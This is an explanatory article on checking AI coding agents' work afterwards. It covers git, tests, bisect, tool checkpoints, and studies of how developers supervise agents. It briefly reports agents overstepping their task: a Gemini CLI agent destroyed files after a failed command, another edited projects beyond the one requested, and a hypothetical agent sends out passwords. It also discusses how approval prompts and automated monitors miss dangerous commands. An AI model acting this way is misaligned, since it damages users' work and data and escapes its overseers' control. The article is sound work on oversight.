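# Checking AI agents' work afterwards with version control, tests and rollback

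## Two ways to check an agent: before it acts and after

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions with tools, such as editing files, running commands or calling online services. Agents make mistakes, and the person in charge can look for them before an action runs or afterwards. Many programmers have moved towards after-the-fact checking, which means finding and repairing an agent's errors once its actions have run, instead of judging each action beforehand. They rely on saved versions, tests and undo to expose and reverse the errors.

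Suppose a shop's invoice page prints prices with four decimals, 5.0200 instead of 5.02, and the shop's programmer asks an agent to fix it. The agent works under permission prompts, which let the programmer allow or refuse each action before it runs. The programmer allows the agent to search the project's files. It then asks to change one line in a shared file so that a function there rounds every amount to two decimals. This plainly fits the request, so the programmer allows it, and then allows the agent to save its work. The change introduces a bug, because the tax calculation uses the same function and now rounds the tax on each item before adding up. Three items at 5.02 with 20% tax should come to 18.07, but the new invoice comes to 18.06.

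The programmer now runs the task again under auto-approve, which means any setting where actions run without asking the person, with or without an automated check. Before starting the agent, the programmer makes a commit, a saved version of the project's tracked files in a version control system such as git. After the agent finishes on its own, the programmer reads the diff, a line-by-line listing of what changed since the commit. The diff is one line long and looks fine. The programmer then runs the test suite, a set of programs that run the software and compare the results with what is expected. One test builds an invoice for three items, and the result is 18.06 instead of the expected 18.07. The programmer returns the project to the commit (a rollback) and asks again, this time for rounding on the page only.

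The agent made the same mistake both times. The approval prompt showed the programmer only one plausible line, while the finished run produced a wrong total that a test caught. A programmer who approves every step can also run the tests, but then approving the steps took time and didn't catch the mistake. If no test had covered tax, the diff would have looked as harmless as the prompt did.

Commercial tools let users check an agent's work before or after it acts. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, has a Manual mode that stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Another mode allows file edits without stopping, for people who would rather read the diff "after the fact". In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. A bypass mode removes that review too, and Anthropic recommends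 it only inside isolated containers and virtual machines. Such isolation, called a sandbox, limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach, whereas an approval prompt determines whether an action runs at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the bypass mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### The argument for judging results

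Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early, explicit case for checking afterwards in *GoEx*. They call approval in advance "pre-facto validation" and the alternative "post-facto validation", in which a person judges what an action produced instead of the proposed action or the steps that led to it. They argue that code is notoriously hard to understand by reading it, so in many cases people will find it much easier to look at what the code did.

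Running an agent's actions without reviewing them first is risky, so the case for checking afterwards depends on two safeguards. One is undo, and the other is what Patil and colleagues call damage confinement, a limit on how bad the worst outcome can be when an action can't be undone. Their running example is an assistant that should email the user's boss but instead sends something sensitive to the wrong person. A sent email can't be reliably undone, so the user might let the assistant read mail but not send it. How strict the limit should be depends on how much risk the user will accept. Someone may accept a pizza being delivered to the wrong address but still not give the assistant access to their bank account.

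Patil and colleagues built a system, GoEx, to show that existing software could support both undoing an agent's actions and confining the damage they do. For files and databases, GoEx offers versioning or reversal. Under versioning, git keeps the earlier files, or the database holds a change open until the user accepts it or rolls it back. This guarantees that the change can be undone, but it uses more storage or slows the system. Under reversal, a language model writes a second operation meant to cancel the first, and GoEx tests the pair in an isolated container. Reversal scales better with many users but guarantees nothing, partly because the model also writes the test. For online services, GoEx keeps a table of actions and their reversals and records which ones worked, on the philosophy that the model may be "wrong at most once". Its method of confining damage is cruder. GoEx looks for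 a service's name in the user's request, so a request mentioning Slack unlocks only the Slack password.

A sandbox isn't enough on its own, because it protects what lies outside it but doesn't check whether the result is what the user intended. The invoice bug could still occur inside a perfect sandbox.

The undo half of the proposal draws on older work on databases. In the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987, each step of a long job has a compensating action, which makes up for the step without erasing it, as a refund does for a charge. If the job fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) lists several agent systems that borrow this idea of treating work as a transaction, including STRATUS, where a separate undo agent keeps a stack of everything the others have done. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026),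 several 2026 studies show that an agent restored to an earlier point can repeat actions that have already reached the outside world, such as mailing invoices to customers, unless the system records which effects it has released.

All of this is a design argument. Patil and colleagues did not study whether people judge results better than proposals, and they concede that their advocacy is "somewhat philosophical". They write that tasting a cake is a better check than reviewing its recipe, but that for an audit report it may be preferable to check the process.

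Later evidence supports the premise about proposals better than the premise about results. In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people approving prompts stopped a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after fifty prompts. So part of the trouble is tedium, and people may look no more closely at the fiftieth result of the day than at the fiftieth prompt.

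In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use an agent that works in a web browser. Ten of twelve attempts to find how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer, even though the participants could watch the agent, edit its plan and take over. In a later study with twelve people, an improved display helped participants find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. These samples are tiny. One result does favour Patil and colleagues. Among three trial displays, people found errors least often with the one that laid out the agent's process and most often with a summary built around the task's requirements. People who accepted wrong answers often said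 the agent's process had seemed "reasonable".

You can run software to see if it works, but you can't do that with an aquarium price. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives this difference as a reason why supervision by results may spread more slowly outside software: programmers can test and compare an agent's work before releasing it, while checking work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. The claim that results are easier to judge seems safest where the user has an independent standard for a correct result, such as the test in the invoice task.

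Bad work can meet even a good standard. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a biology laboratory that asked an agent to average the walking speeds of a group of fruit flies with a light on and off. The numbers fell within tolerance, but when the researchers read the record of the run, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong". This is the same problem as in the audit report, and here a check of the output alone would have missed it.

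Programs can check some proposals with little computation, so the contrast between hard proposals and easy results applies to human readers. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes an automatic check that caught 95.8% of invalid shell commands before they ran, but wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. In the same work, when an agent specified its edits by line number and the file had shifted by one line, the edits corrupted 99.1% of the files without raising an error, so a user who waited for something to break would find out late.

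### What has to go right

Checking afterwards prevents harm from an error only if the error leaves a record or visible effect that a person or program could find, someone notices the error, and someone restores the earlier state before the effect spreads. In the invoice task, git recorded the changed line, the test exposed the wrong total, and the programmer rolled back before the shop had sent any invoices.

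Put invented numbers on these. Suppose 95% of an agent's errors leave a trace, someone notices 80% of those in time to act, and a full restore succeeds for 90% of the errors noticed. The share caught harmlessly is then

0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.68.

Out of 100 errors, 5 leave no trace, 19 leave a trace that nobody notices, and about 8 are noticed but can't be repaired. So almost a third of the errors get through, even though each of the three safeguards is fairly good.

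The product can never be higher than its smallest factor. If the user has perfect records and perfect undo but notices only 40% of the errors, the result is 40%. Better undo therefore does little for someone who never reads the diff. With the original numbers, perfect records would raise the total from 68% to 72%, perfect restoration would raise it to 76%, and perfect noticing would raise it to about 86%.

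The multiplication is valid only if each percentage is a share of the errors that got past the previous step. Multiplying three figures from separate studies could be badly misleading, because the steps affect one another. An error that leaves a faint trace tends to surface later, when it is harder to reverse. Patil and colleagues note that when feedback arrives late, other work may already depend on the mistake.

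In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a case in which a user asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded, and its move commands destroyed the files one after another. The user noticed almost at once that the files were gone, but the agent could not bring them back. Vanlightly concludes that people have to prepare for recovery in advance, with logs, old versions or backups that do not depend on the agent, because the confusion that caused the damage also undermines the agent's attempts at repair.

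Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, argue that restoration is exact only if a full record of the prior state exists, the person or agent in charge can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Emailing invoices to customers fails the last condition, as do other actions that no one can take back. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls learning about such an action after it has run "notification rather than control".

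Even when an agent's changes are private, a delayed restore can erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a later edit change another paragraph, and then restored the whole old file. This erased both edits in all four variants they tried. A merge that removed only the agent's change kept the later one. When both edits changed the same line, the merge program left the file unchanged rather than keep one edit over the other.

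### Watching live, and not checking at all

Checking an agent's work afterwards is different from watching it live, though people sometimes group the two because neither relies on permission prompts. Someone watching live follows the actions as they happen and interrupts when one looks wrong. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users both auto-approve and interrupt more often than newcomers, which suggests that many of them are watching.

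Watching an agent live and checking its work afterwards have different weaknesses. A live watcher can cut a bad run short, so that an agent mailing wrong invoices stops after three customers instead of three hundred. But the watcher has to be there and understand each step in the seconds before the next one. Passi and Singh point out that live watching involves the same overwhelming amount of detail as reading the logs later, but with a time limit. In the invoice task, the watcher would have seen the same innocent-looking line that the prompt displayed. A later checker can take as long as the tests need, but the tradeoff is detection delay, the time between an agent's error and someone noticing it. Many programmers combine the two methods. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a user who stays nearby and able to interrupt but relies mostly on evidence the agent can produce, such as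 passing tests.

Letting an agent run and never looking at its work differs from after-the-fact checking, though the two look similar from the outside. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, the programmer Willison (2026) reserves the term "vibe coding" for people who don't look at the code. Andrej Karpathy, who coined it, wrote in a post that Willison reproduces, "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore." Karpathy did paste error messages back to the agent, so mistakes that produced one could still be fixed. The invoice that is a cent short produces no error message. The commit and the diff exist, but nobody reads them, so the middle factor in the product drops towards zero.

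Willison used to see a clear line between accepting an agent's code without review and professional work, but now finds it blurring. As agents have become more reliable, he has stopped reviewing every line they write, even for software that other people depend on. He compares this to using an image-resizing service built by another team in the company, where one reads the documentation, uses the service, and looks at its code only when something goes wrong. The comparison makes him uneasy because an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose, and because each unreviewed success makes it easier to trust the agent at the wrong moment. His approach still counts as checking after the fact, since he would look at the code if something failed. But an error can then go undetected until the software fails for a user, quite possibly a customer.

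## How people work when they stop approving each step

Most of the large-scale evidence on how people supervise coding agents comes from Anthropic, which can analyse the usage records of its own product. In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how often people let Claude Code run without any manual approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time. The share rose gradually with experience and passed 40% by the 750th session.

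Interruptions rose too. Anthropic counted them per turn, meaning one stretch of the agent's work until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced people about 9%. Users who approve each step can refuse one at the permission prompt, but without prompts they have to stop the agent midway. They have to be watching a run to interrupt it, so live watching must replace some of the approvals. Anthropic concludes that experienced users do "some form of active monitoring".

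Only some interruptions are attempts to catch an agent's errors. Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% users already had enough help to carry on alone, and in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing or committing. These last two groups were not catching an error, and some of them were stopping the agent to start their own checks.

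The rise is also small in absolute terms. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported it under a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that a typical session has about four turns. If interruptions fell on turns at random, a newcomer would interrupt at least once in 19% of four-turn sessions (1 − 0.95⁴), and an experienced user in 31% (1 − 0.91⁴). Interruptions probably cluster in sessions that go badly, which would make the true shares lower. So in most sessions even experienced users never step in. In some of those sessions the user was watching and saw nothing wrong, and in others the user was doing something else.

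Anthropic suggests other possible causes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also started everyone under permission prompts at the time, so part of the shift towards auto-approve may be people eventually changing the setting. Anthropic plotted the auto-approve and interruption rates against experience, which doesn't show whether the same people do both. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

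### Prompts that people no longer read

Figures Anthropic published in August 2026 show that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. People evidently object more often to a description of what the agent intends to do than to a single command.

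As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands (text commands to the operating system) without asking. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. Anthropic treats the two as practically equivalent, since a Python program can also delete files or contact a server. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Apart from these rules, 62% of users had at some point used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Someone with a broad rule may appear to still work under prompts, so the 20% and 40% from February probably understate how much runs unapproved.

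From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, where an automated check replaces the prompts, the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. Enterprise customers and those using the model through cloud providers still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to switch them as well. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week. The February curve therefore describes conditions that no longer apply to many users. At that time, people who stopped approving steps had chosen to, usually after some practice. Newcomers on these plans now start without the prompts and may never develop the habit of judging single actions.

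Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the 97% figure in the same post that announced and defended the new default. It also reported that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans deliver about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that others can review before they enter the main version. But teams that adopted auto mode early may already have been more productive or keener on agents. The approval counts are harder to dismiss, though no outsider has access to comparable records. Willison, who doesn't work for Anthropic, agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real", but pointed out that the automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the company's own test.

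### The routine, step by step

Usage records show which settings people choose but little about what they do once the agent has stopped, so several groups of researchers have watched or interviewed programmers to find out. Together, their accounts describe roughly the routine the shop's programmer followed in the second run of the invoice task: commit, let the agent run, read the diff, run the tests or just try the program, then keep the result or go back to the commit and ask again.

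Few programmers in these studies follow every step, and committing first is the least documented step. Between August and October 2025, Huang, Reyna and colleagues observed 13 experienced developers for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 more for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025). Two of the developers they observed and two survey respondents described using version control to make rollbacks easier. Others may do this without thinking it worth mentioning.

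Task size affects the checking that follows, because a small task leaves a short diff that a person can read. Huang and colleagues found that developers had the agent carry out a median of 1.8 steps per prompt. Two developers had drawn up plans of about 70 steps with the agent's help, but never let it execute more than six at a time. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and found that developers also split work into pieces they could test separately.

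The studies disagree most about how closely people watch the run. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) had 19 Microsoft developers use the Cursor coding agent on 33 open issues in open-source projects they had worked on before. The developers followed the agent live for 84% of their prompts, although they were free to do something else, and stopped it early in only 11%. That is close to the 9% of turns in Anthropic's records, so people can watch most of the time and still rarely interrupt. But the people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said they rarely watched and at most glanced at the log. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long.

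The settings probably explain much of the difference. Most of Kumar and colleagues' participants were new to Cursor, were working on a researcher's computer and had been told to think aloud, which would make people more attentive. The interviewees described ordinary working days with tools they used every week, and their small tasks finished quickly. The interviews seem the better guide to daily practice, though people's memories of their own habits aren't very reliable.

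After the run, most people read the code. Kumar and colleagues' participants looked at the diff after 67% of the responses that changed code, but read the agent's explanation after only 31%. Among the 13 people Huang and colleagues observed, nine, all working in their own field, reviewed every change the agent made. Three others were working in unfamiliar areas and didn't necessarily read the code. They monitored the agent's decisions and judged the running program by clicking through the interface or using a debugger. So the people least able to judge a diff relied on the program's behaviour. That is a sensible way to check an animated banner, but it would probably not have exposed the invoice that was a cent short.

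How closely people review an agent's code also depends on what the code is for. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees read and approved every line of software that belonged to a larger system, because colleagues would ask how it worked. Another, who builds many prototypes for demonstrations, was content to let the agent "just run wild".

Developers often checked the agent's work by running the software, but mostly did this themselves. In Kumar and colleagues' study, participants ran tests, read execution logs or debugged by hand in 21 of the 33 issues, and they seldom asked the agent to do it. Five of the 13 developers in Huang and colleagues' study tested more systematically with agents than they had before. One had the agent generate tests for every change.

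People departed most from the textbook routine at the last step, where they mostly repaired the agent's work instead of keeping or discarding it. Kumar and colleagues' participants rejected the agent's code changes only 10% of the time, and went back to an earlier checkpoint (a copy the tool saves automatically) in 15% of the issues. In 52% of their requests for code changes, they asked the agent to improve something it had already written. Some regretted this. One participant warned that asking the agent to fix its own mistakes can mean following it further down the wrong path, and that reverting or explaining the task again would be better.

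Each fix also adds to the checking. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they felt they had to review the whole result again after every fix, because the agent might have changed something else. A developer who commits between rounds can read each fix as its own short diff, rather than looking for the mistake in a diff that keeps growing.

The routine does not cover all damage. In Cursor, the developers could reject an edit before it became final, but terminal commands took effect at once. While one of Kumar and colleagues' participants was reading a test log, the agent ran new tests nobody had requested, and the log was lost. Another participant had to abandon an issue after a long series of commands corrupted the working environment. Going back to the last commit might not have fixed either problem, because git often does not track test logs or installed software.

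### Whether later checking makes up for the skipped prompts

People who defend skipping the prompts often assume that developers use the attention they save to check the result. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) collected the most direct evidence on whether they do in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. In August and September 2026 they surveyed developers who use coding agents, half of them daily. After discarding incomplete, rushed and suspicious answers, they had 203 responses, mostly from the United States.

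The most common way of reviewing an agent's code was comparing the output with the requirements, which 63% said they do. They also reported inspecting diffs (56%) and relying on automated tests or continuous integration (38%), a service that runs the tests and other checks on every proposed change. Only 20% log or audit what the agent did. The case for checking code afterwards rests largely on diffs and tests, but by their own account a large minority don't read the diffs and most don't rely on tests.

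Wu and colleagues also asked how often people approve an agent's actions without looking closely. The survey covered seven kinds of action, including running destructive commands, reading secrets and changing production settings, and 64% of people often approved at least one kind this way. The share was 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a gap that could easily be chance.

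Of the 202 people who answered both questions, 129 often approve some actions unread, and 64 of those (50%) review the code carefully afterwards. Of the other 73, 41 (56%) do. Careful review is about as common among people who often approve actions unread as among the rest, or slightly less so. It would be more common among them if people were replacing one check with the other.

Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved more actions unread in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action type that Wu and colleagues tested. They also looked for a link between autonomy and safeguards, such as restricting what the agent can reach or requiring extra human review of risky changes, and found no significant link in any of 110 combinations. With 203 people and so many comparisons, the survey could have missed a modest link, and Wu and colleagues caution that a non-significant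 result doesn't prove there is none. Still, if heavy delegators regularly compensated with more safeguards, the survey should have found some sign of it.

Developers who inspect diffs were an exception. They were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action unread, including destructive commands and reading secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. That may hold for edits, but reading a password file produces no diff. Perhaps some developers are careful both before and after approving. That would also count against the idea that later checks compensate for unread approvals, because the people who check most at the end would be those who need to least.

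The survey by Wu and colleagues more accurately describes people who click through prompts than it does people who have turned them off. A developer in bypass mode sees no prompts to approve carelessly, and Wu and colleagues did not ask about rules that approve certain actions in advance. People who have turned prompts off may be more likely to have a deliberate system of commits and tests, or more likely to have stopped caring.

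Reviewing the code can't make up for every unread action. Suppose the agent fixing the invoice page had also read a file of passwords and sent its contents to an outside service. The diff would show the one changed line, and every test could pass. Only a record of the agent's actions, or a limit on what it could reach, would help, and 80% of the respondents don't report keeping such a record. Yet the actions they most often approved without close review, at 36%, were those that accessed the internet, outside services or connected tools. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case, in which an interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed other projects too. If each project had its own version history, the diff for the intended project would have looked normal.

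Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, and found mixed habits. Of those who answered the questions on permissions and oversight, 69.2% interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary, 52.3% check the result once it has finished, and 40.2% let it run with little active monitoring. People could tick several answers, and many evidently vary their approach. In the same survey, 20.6% approve requests by default. One interviewee was wary of letting an agent delete anything and relied on backups and git to recover from mistakes. Another said of the agent's work, "just hope it does the right thing".

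In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70.1% said they oversee the agent more closely when the work is important or risky. Deadlines can have the opposite effect, and one interviewee with three hours to deliver something described testing the code without reading any of it and shipping it if it worked. Wu and colleagues found little sign that developers are more careful when the stakes are higher. Those working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical or medical harm, approved six of the seven kinds of action unread more often than other developers did. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved something unread, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users probably hear more such stories, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had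 used agents.

So the later check is subject to the same pressures that weakened the approval prompts. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce, and half admitted that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Checking at the end removes the constant interruptions, but it leaves all the reading until the work already looks done.

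The claim in Huang and colleagues' title that professionals "control" their agents needs to be read with some care. They recruited survey respondents through the GitHub pages of AI projects, and about 6% of those they contacted replied, so the sample leans towards enthusiasts with opinions about good practice. The 13 developers they observed knew that researchers were watching. In 2025, none of the 99 survey respondents thought agents were suitable for working completely on their own. A year later, four in ten of Salerno and colleagues' respondents reported letting an agent run with little monitoring. The samples differ too much to prove a trend towards less monitoring, but Anthropic's records also suggest one.

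Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions can't show how much checking people do afterwards. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if it achieved what the user wanted and left firm evidence, such as a matching commit, passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. When users showed at least intermediate expertise in the task, 91 to 92% of sessions reached at least partial success, but only 28 to 33% reached verified success. Some of the remaining work surely went unchecked, and people tested or committed some of it later, in another window. Anthropic also can't see whether anyone went on to use the code, so a programmer who read the diff the next morning and discarded half of it would look the same in these records as one who never opened it.

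## Version history and checkpoints: what they record and restore

To review an agent's changes as a diff or discard them, a person needs a copy of the state from before the run. Programmers get that copy from their own git commits and from the checkpoints that many agent tools save. Both work well for ordinary source files but leave out much of what an agent can change.

### How git keeps versions

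Git works with three copies of a project. The working files are the ordinary files in the project folder, which the programmer and the agent both edit. The index holds the changes picked out, or "staged", for the next commit. The commits sit in a hidden folder named `.git` inside the project. Each commit holds the content of every tracked file at one moment, with a date, a message and a pointer to the commit before it. A new file becomes tracked only when someone adds it to the index.

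In the invoice task, the programmer commits before starting the agent, and git gives the commit an identifier, say `a1b2`. The agent changes one line in the shared file. The command `git diff` then compares the working files with the index and prints the old line above the new one.

Plain `git diff` can miss changes. It doesn't show a file the agent has just created, because git isn't tracking it yet, or a change the agent has staged, because the index already contains it. If the agent commits its own work, the output is empty. It is safer to run `git diff a1b2`, which compares against the starting commit, and then `git status`, which lists untracked files. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a `/diff` command that covers staged, unstaged and untracked changes together, according to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*.

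Git has several commands for going back, and they differ in what they destroy:

- `git restore` on a file overwrites the working copy with the version in the index. Any unstaged edits in that file disappear, including the programmer's own, and git has no copy of them.
- `git reset --hard a1b2` moves the project back to that commit and overwrites every tracked file to match. Uncommitted edits to those files are gone. Later commits drop out of the visible history, but git keeps a log of where things used to point, by default for at least 30 days, so an expert can usually recover them. Without `--hard`, the usual form of the command moves the history back and leaves the working files alone.
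- `git revert` erases nothing. It adds a new commit that makes the opposite change, so the history shows both the mistake and the correction.
- `git clean` deletes untracked files. A hard reset generally leaves these in place, so a stray file that the agent created can go on affecting the program after the programmer thinks the run is undone.

A reset is quick and tidy for work that exists only on the programmer's machine. Once colleagues have copied the commits, a reset leaves their history different from the programmer's. A revert is then the better choice because everyone receives it like any other change.

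A programmer can also keep the agent's commits on a branch, a named line of commits separate from the main one, and discard bad work by deleting the branch. But a project folder shows one branch at a time, so two agents in one folder would overwrite each other's files. Git worktrees prevent this. Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* explains that each worktree has its own files and branch but shares the repository's history and its remote, the copy on a server. OpenAI's *Codex app features* lists a worktree as one of the modes for a task in the Codex app.

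Because worktrees share branches, a misbehaving agent in one worktree can delete a branch that belongs to another agent. All worktrees also share Git's stash, which stores unfinished changes, so one agent can remove changes that another put there. *Why AI coding agents still overwrite each other's work* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that agents in separate worktrees may use the same development database, where one can clear the other's test data.

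### Finding the commit that introduced a fault

Going back to an earlier version is simple when the programmer notices the mistake at once. But suppose a customer complains three weeks later that a three-item invoice is a cent short, and the project has gained 128 commits since the last version known to be right. The programmer writes a test to check that the invoice comes to 18.07, and uses it to find the commit that broke the total.

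Trying the commits one at a time could take more than a hundred tests. Git has a command, `git bisect`, that halves the range each time. Number the commits 1 to 128 and suppose that commit 45 holds the fault. The programmer tests the project as it stood at commit 64 and gets 18.06, so the fault came in at 64 or earlier. Commit 32 gives 18.07, so the fault came in after that. The search goes on like this:

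| Commit tested | Total | Commits still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | wrong | 1 to 64 |
| 32 | right | 33 to 64 |
| 48 | wrong | 33 to 48 |
| 40 | right | 41 to 48 |
| 44 | right | 45 to 48 |
| 46 | wrong | 45 and 46 |
| 45 | wrong | 45 |

Each test roughly halves the number of commits left to search, so searching *n* commits takes about log₂(*n*) tests, or 7 for 128 commits and 10 for 1,000. Git can run the whole search unattended if the programmer supplies a script that reports whether each version is right or wrong.

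The method works only if the fault persists once introduced and the test always gives the right answer. A single wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the history. If the test is wrong 5% of the time, the chance that seven tests are all correct is 0.95⁷, or about 70%, so the search ends at the wrong commit about 30% of the time. Each commit tested also has to run. Git can skip a broken one, but an agent that commits after every edit, working or not, can leave many versions that can't be tested.

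The search also fails when all the work is in one huge commit. If each of the 128 commits changed 30 lines, seven tests would narrow 3,840 lines down to 30, which somebody can read. If an agent had delivered the same 3,840 lines as one commit, the search couldn't narrow them down at all, and reverting the commit would remove three weeks of good work along with the fault. Teams that squash each pull request into a single commit before merging lose the same detail, even if the agent committed in small steps. The most useful commit is the smallest change that leaves the program working, and people who let agents run for hours have to ask for commits of that size explicitly.

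### The checkpoints that agent tools save

Commits depend on someone remembering to make them. Checkpoints are meant to cover the times when nobody does, and the main coding agents differ a lot in what their checkpoints save.

Claude Code makes a checkpoint at every prompt the user sends. The user can run `/rewind`, pick an earlier prompt, and restore the files, the conversation or both. According to Anthropic's documentation, the tool keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the session's last checkpoint. After that, a rewind can fail without restoring any files.

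These checkpoints cover only the changes that Claude Code makes with its own file-editing tools. Rewinding can't undo changes made by shell commands, and it usually can't undo edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task. Claude Code also skips linked files, whose content is shared with other locations, and warns the user when it does. Anthropic advises people to keep using git for permanent history.

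The limit on shell commands is awkward because the agent chooses how to make an edit. A rewind restores the old rounding line if the agent changed it with the editing tool, but not if it made the same change with `sed`, a common shell program for replacing text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) notes that some researchers now recommend agents that have only a shell. A checkpoint system that tracks only the editing tools would record nothing for such an agent.

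Google's Gemini CLI has two ways to return to an earlier state. The first, checkpointing, is off by default. When it is on, Gemini CLI saves a full snapshot of the project each time a file-editing tool is about to run, according to Google's *Checkpointing*. It stores the snapshot in a second git repository in the user's home folder, and saves the conversation and the pending edit in a separate file. The `/restore` command returns all the project's files to that state and offers the edit again. Shell commands don't trigger a snapshot, but because a restore resets the whole project, it should also undo changes that shell commands made there after the snapshot. The second, `/rewind`, reverses only changes made by the editing tools and leaves manual edits and shell changes as they are, according to Google's *Rewind*.

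Cursor takes automatic snapshots of its agent's changes, stores them on the user's machine apart from git, and cleans them up automatically. Its documentation warns that checkpoints are "not version control" and don't track manual edits. The phrase "Agent changes" leaves unclear whether shell commands count, so a careful user would assume they don't. In the forum thread *Cursor 3*, Cursor's team confirms that the current major version still creates a checkpoint at each prompt where the agent changes code. Deleting a chat deletes its checkpoints, according to an answer in *Checkpoint storage question*. The restore button is missing by design when the agent runs in the cloud or in the background (*Restore Checkpoint not an option*), which is when people are least likely to be watching.

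Codex leaves most of the saving and restoring of versions to the user. OpenAI advises people to make git commits before and after each task. As of May 2026, its list of commands for the terminal version includes no undo or rewind. The code change *feat: git tooling for undo* introduced "ghost commits", snapshots that git stores without attaching them to any branch, but a later change, *chore: un-ship undo*, removed the `/undo` command. Some versions of Codex have an Undo button. One user complained in *Granular change review using Git in Codex* that it typically reverses the whole task when only part of it is bad, and asked for an automatic checkpoint before each task.

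| Tool | What it saves | When | For how long | Changes by shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files its editing tools change, and the conversation | At each prompt | The last 100 checkpoints, for about 30 days | Not covered |
| Cursor | The agent's changes to the code | At each prompt where the agent changes code | Until automatic cleanup, or until the user deletes the chat | Unclear |
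| Gemini CLI, `/restore` | All project files, the conversation and the pending edit | Before each file edit, if the user has turned it on | No stated limit | Covered only inside the project and only after an earlier snapshot |
| Gemini CLI, `/rewind` | Edits by its editing tools, and the conversation | At each prompt | No stated limit | Not covered |
| Codex CLI | Whatever the user commits to git | When the user commits | As long as the repository exists | Covered for tracked files |

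Checkpoints that cover shell commands can also discard the user's own work. In GitHub's Copilot CLI, a rewind returns the entire workspace to an earlier snapshot, which reverses what shell commands did there. GitHub warns that it also reverses the user's own edits since that point and deletes every file created since then, whether or not git tracks it. GitHub says the rewind can't be undone. A programmer who spent an hour fixing one page by hand while the agent worked on another could lose that work.

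Smaller tools have tried other compromises. The Hermes agent from Nous Research takes a snapshot before a shell command such as `sed`, and its rollback keeps the user's hand edits unless the user asks for a full restore. Kilo takes a snapshot at every step but lets the user return only to the point before one of their own messages, so undoing one bad edit also undoes the good edits in the same response. Replit, which hosts the whole development environment on its own servers, has the broadest checkpoints of the three. They include connected databases as well as files, according to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*.

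### Restoring the conversation as well

Going back to a commit restores the files but not the agent's context, the text that the agent works from. If the conversation still describes the rounding change as finished, the agent may carry on as though the line were there. Claude Code and Gemini CLI let users restore the files, the conversation or both. Google tells users who restore only the code that they may need to inform the model. If they rewind the conversation too, the model loses all record of the removed part and may repeat the mistake.

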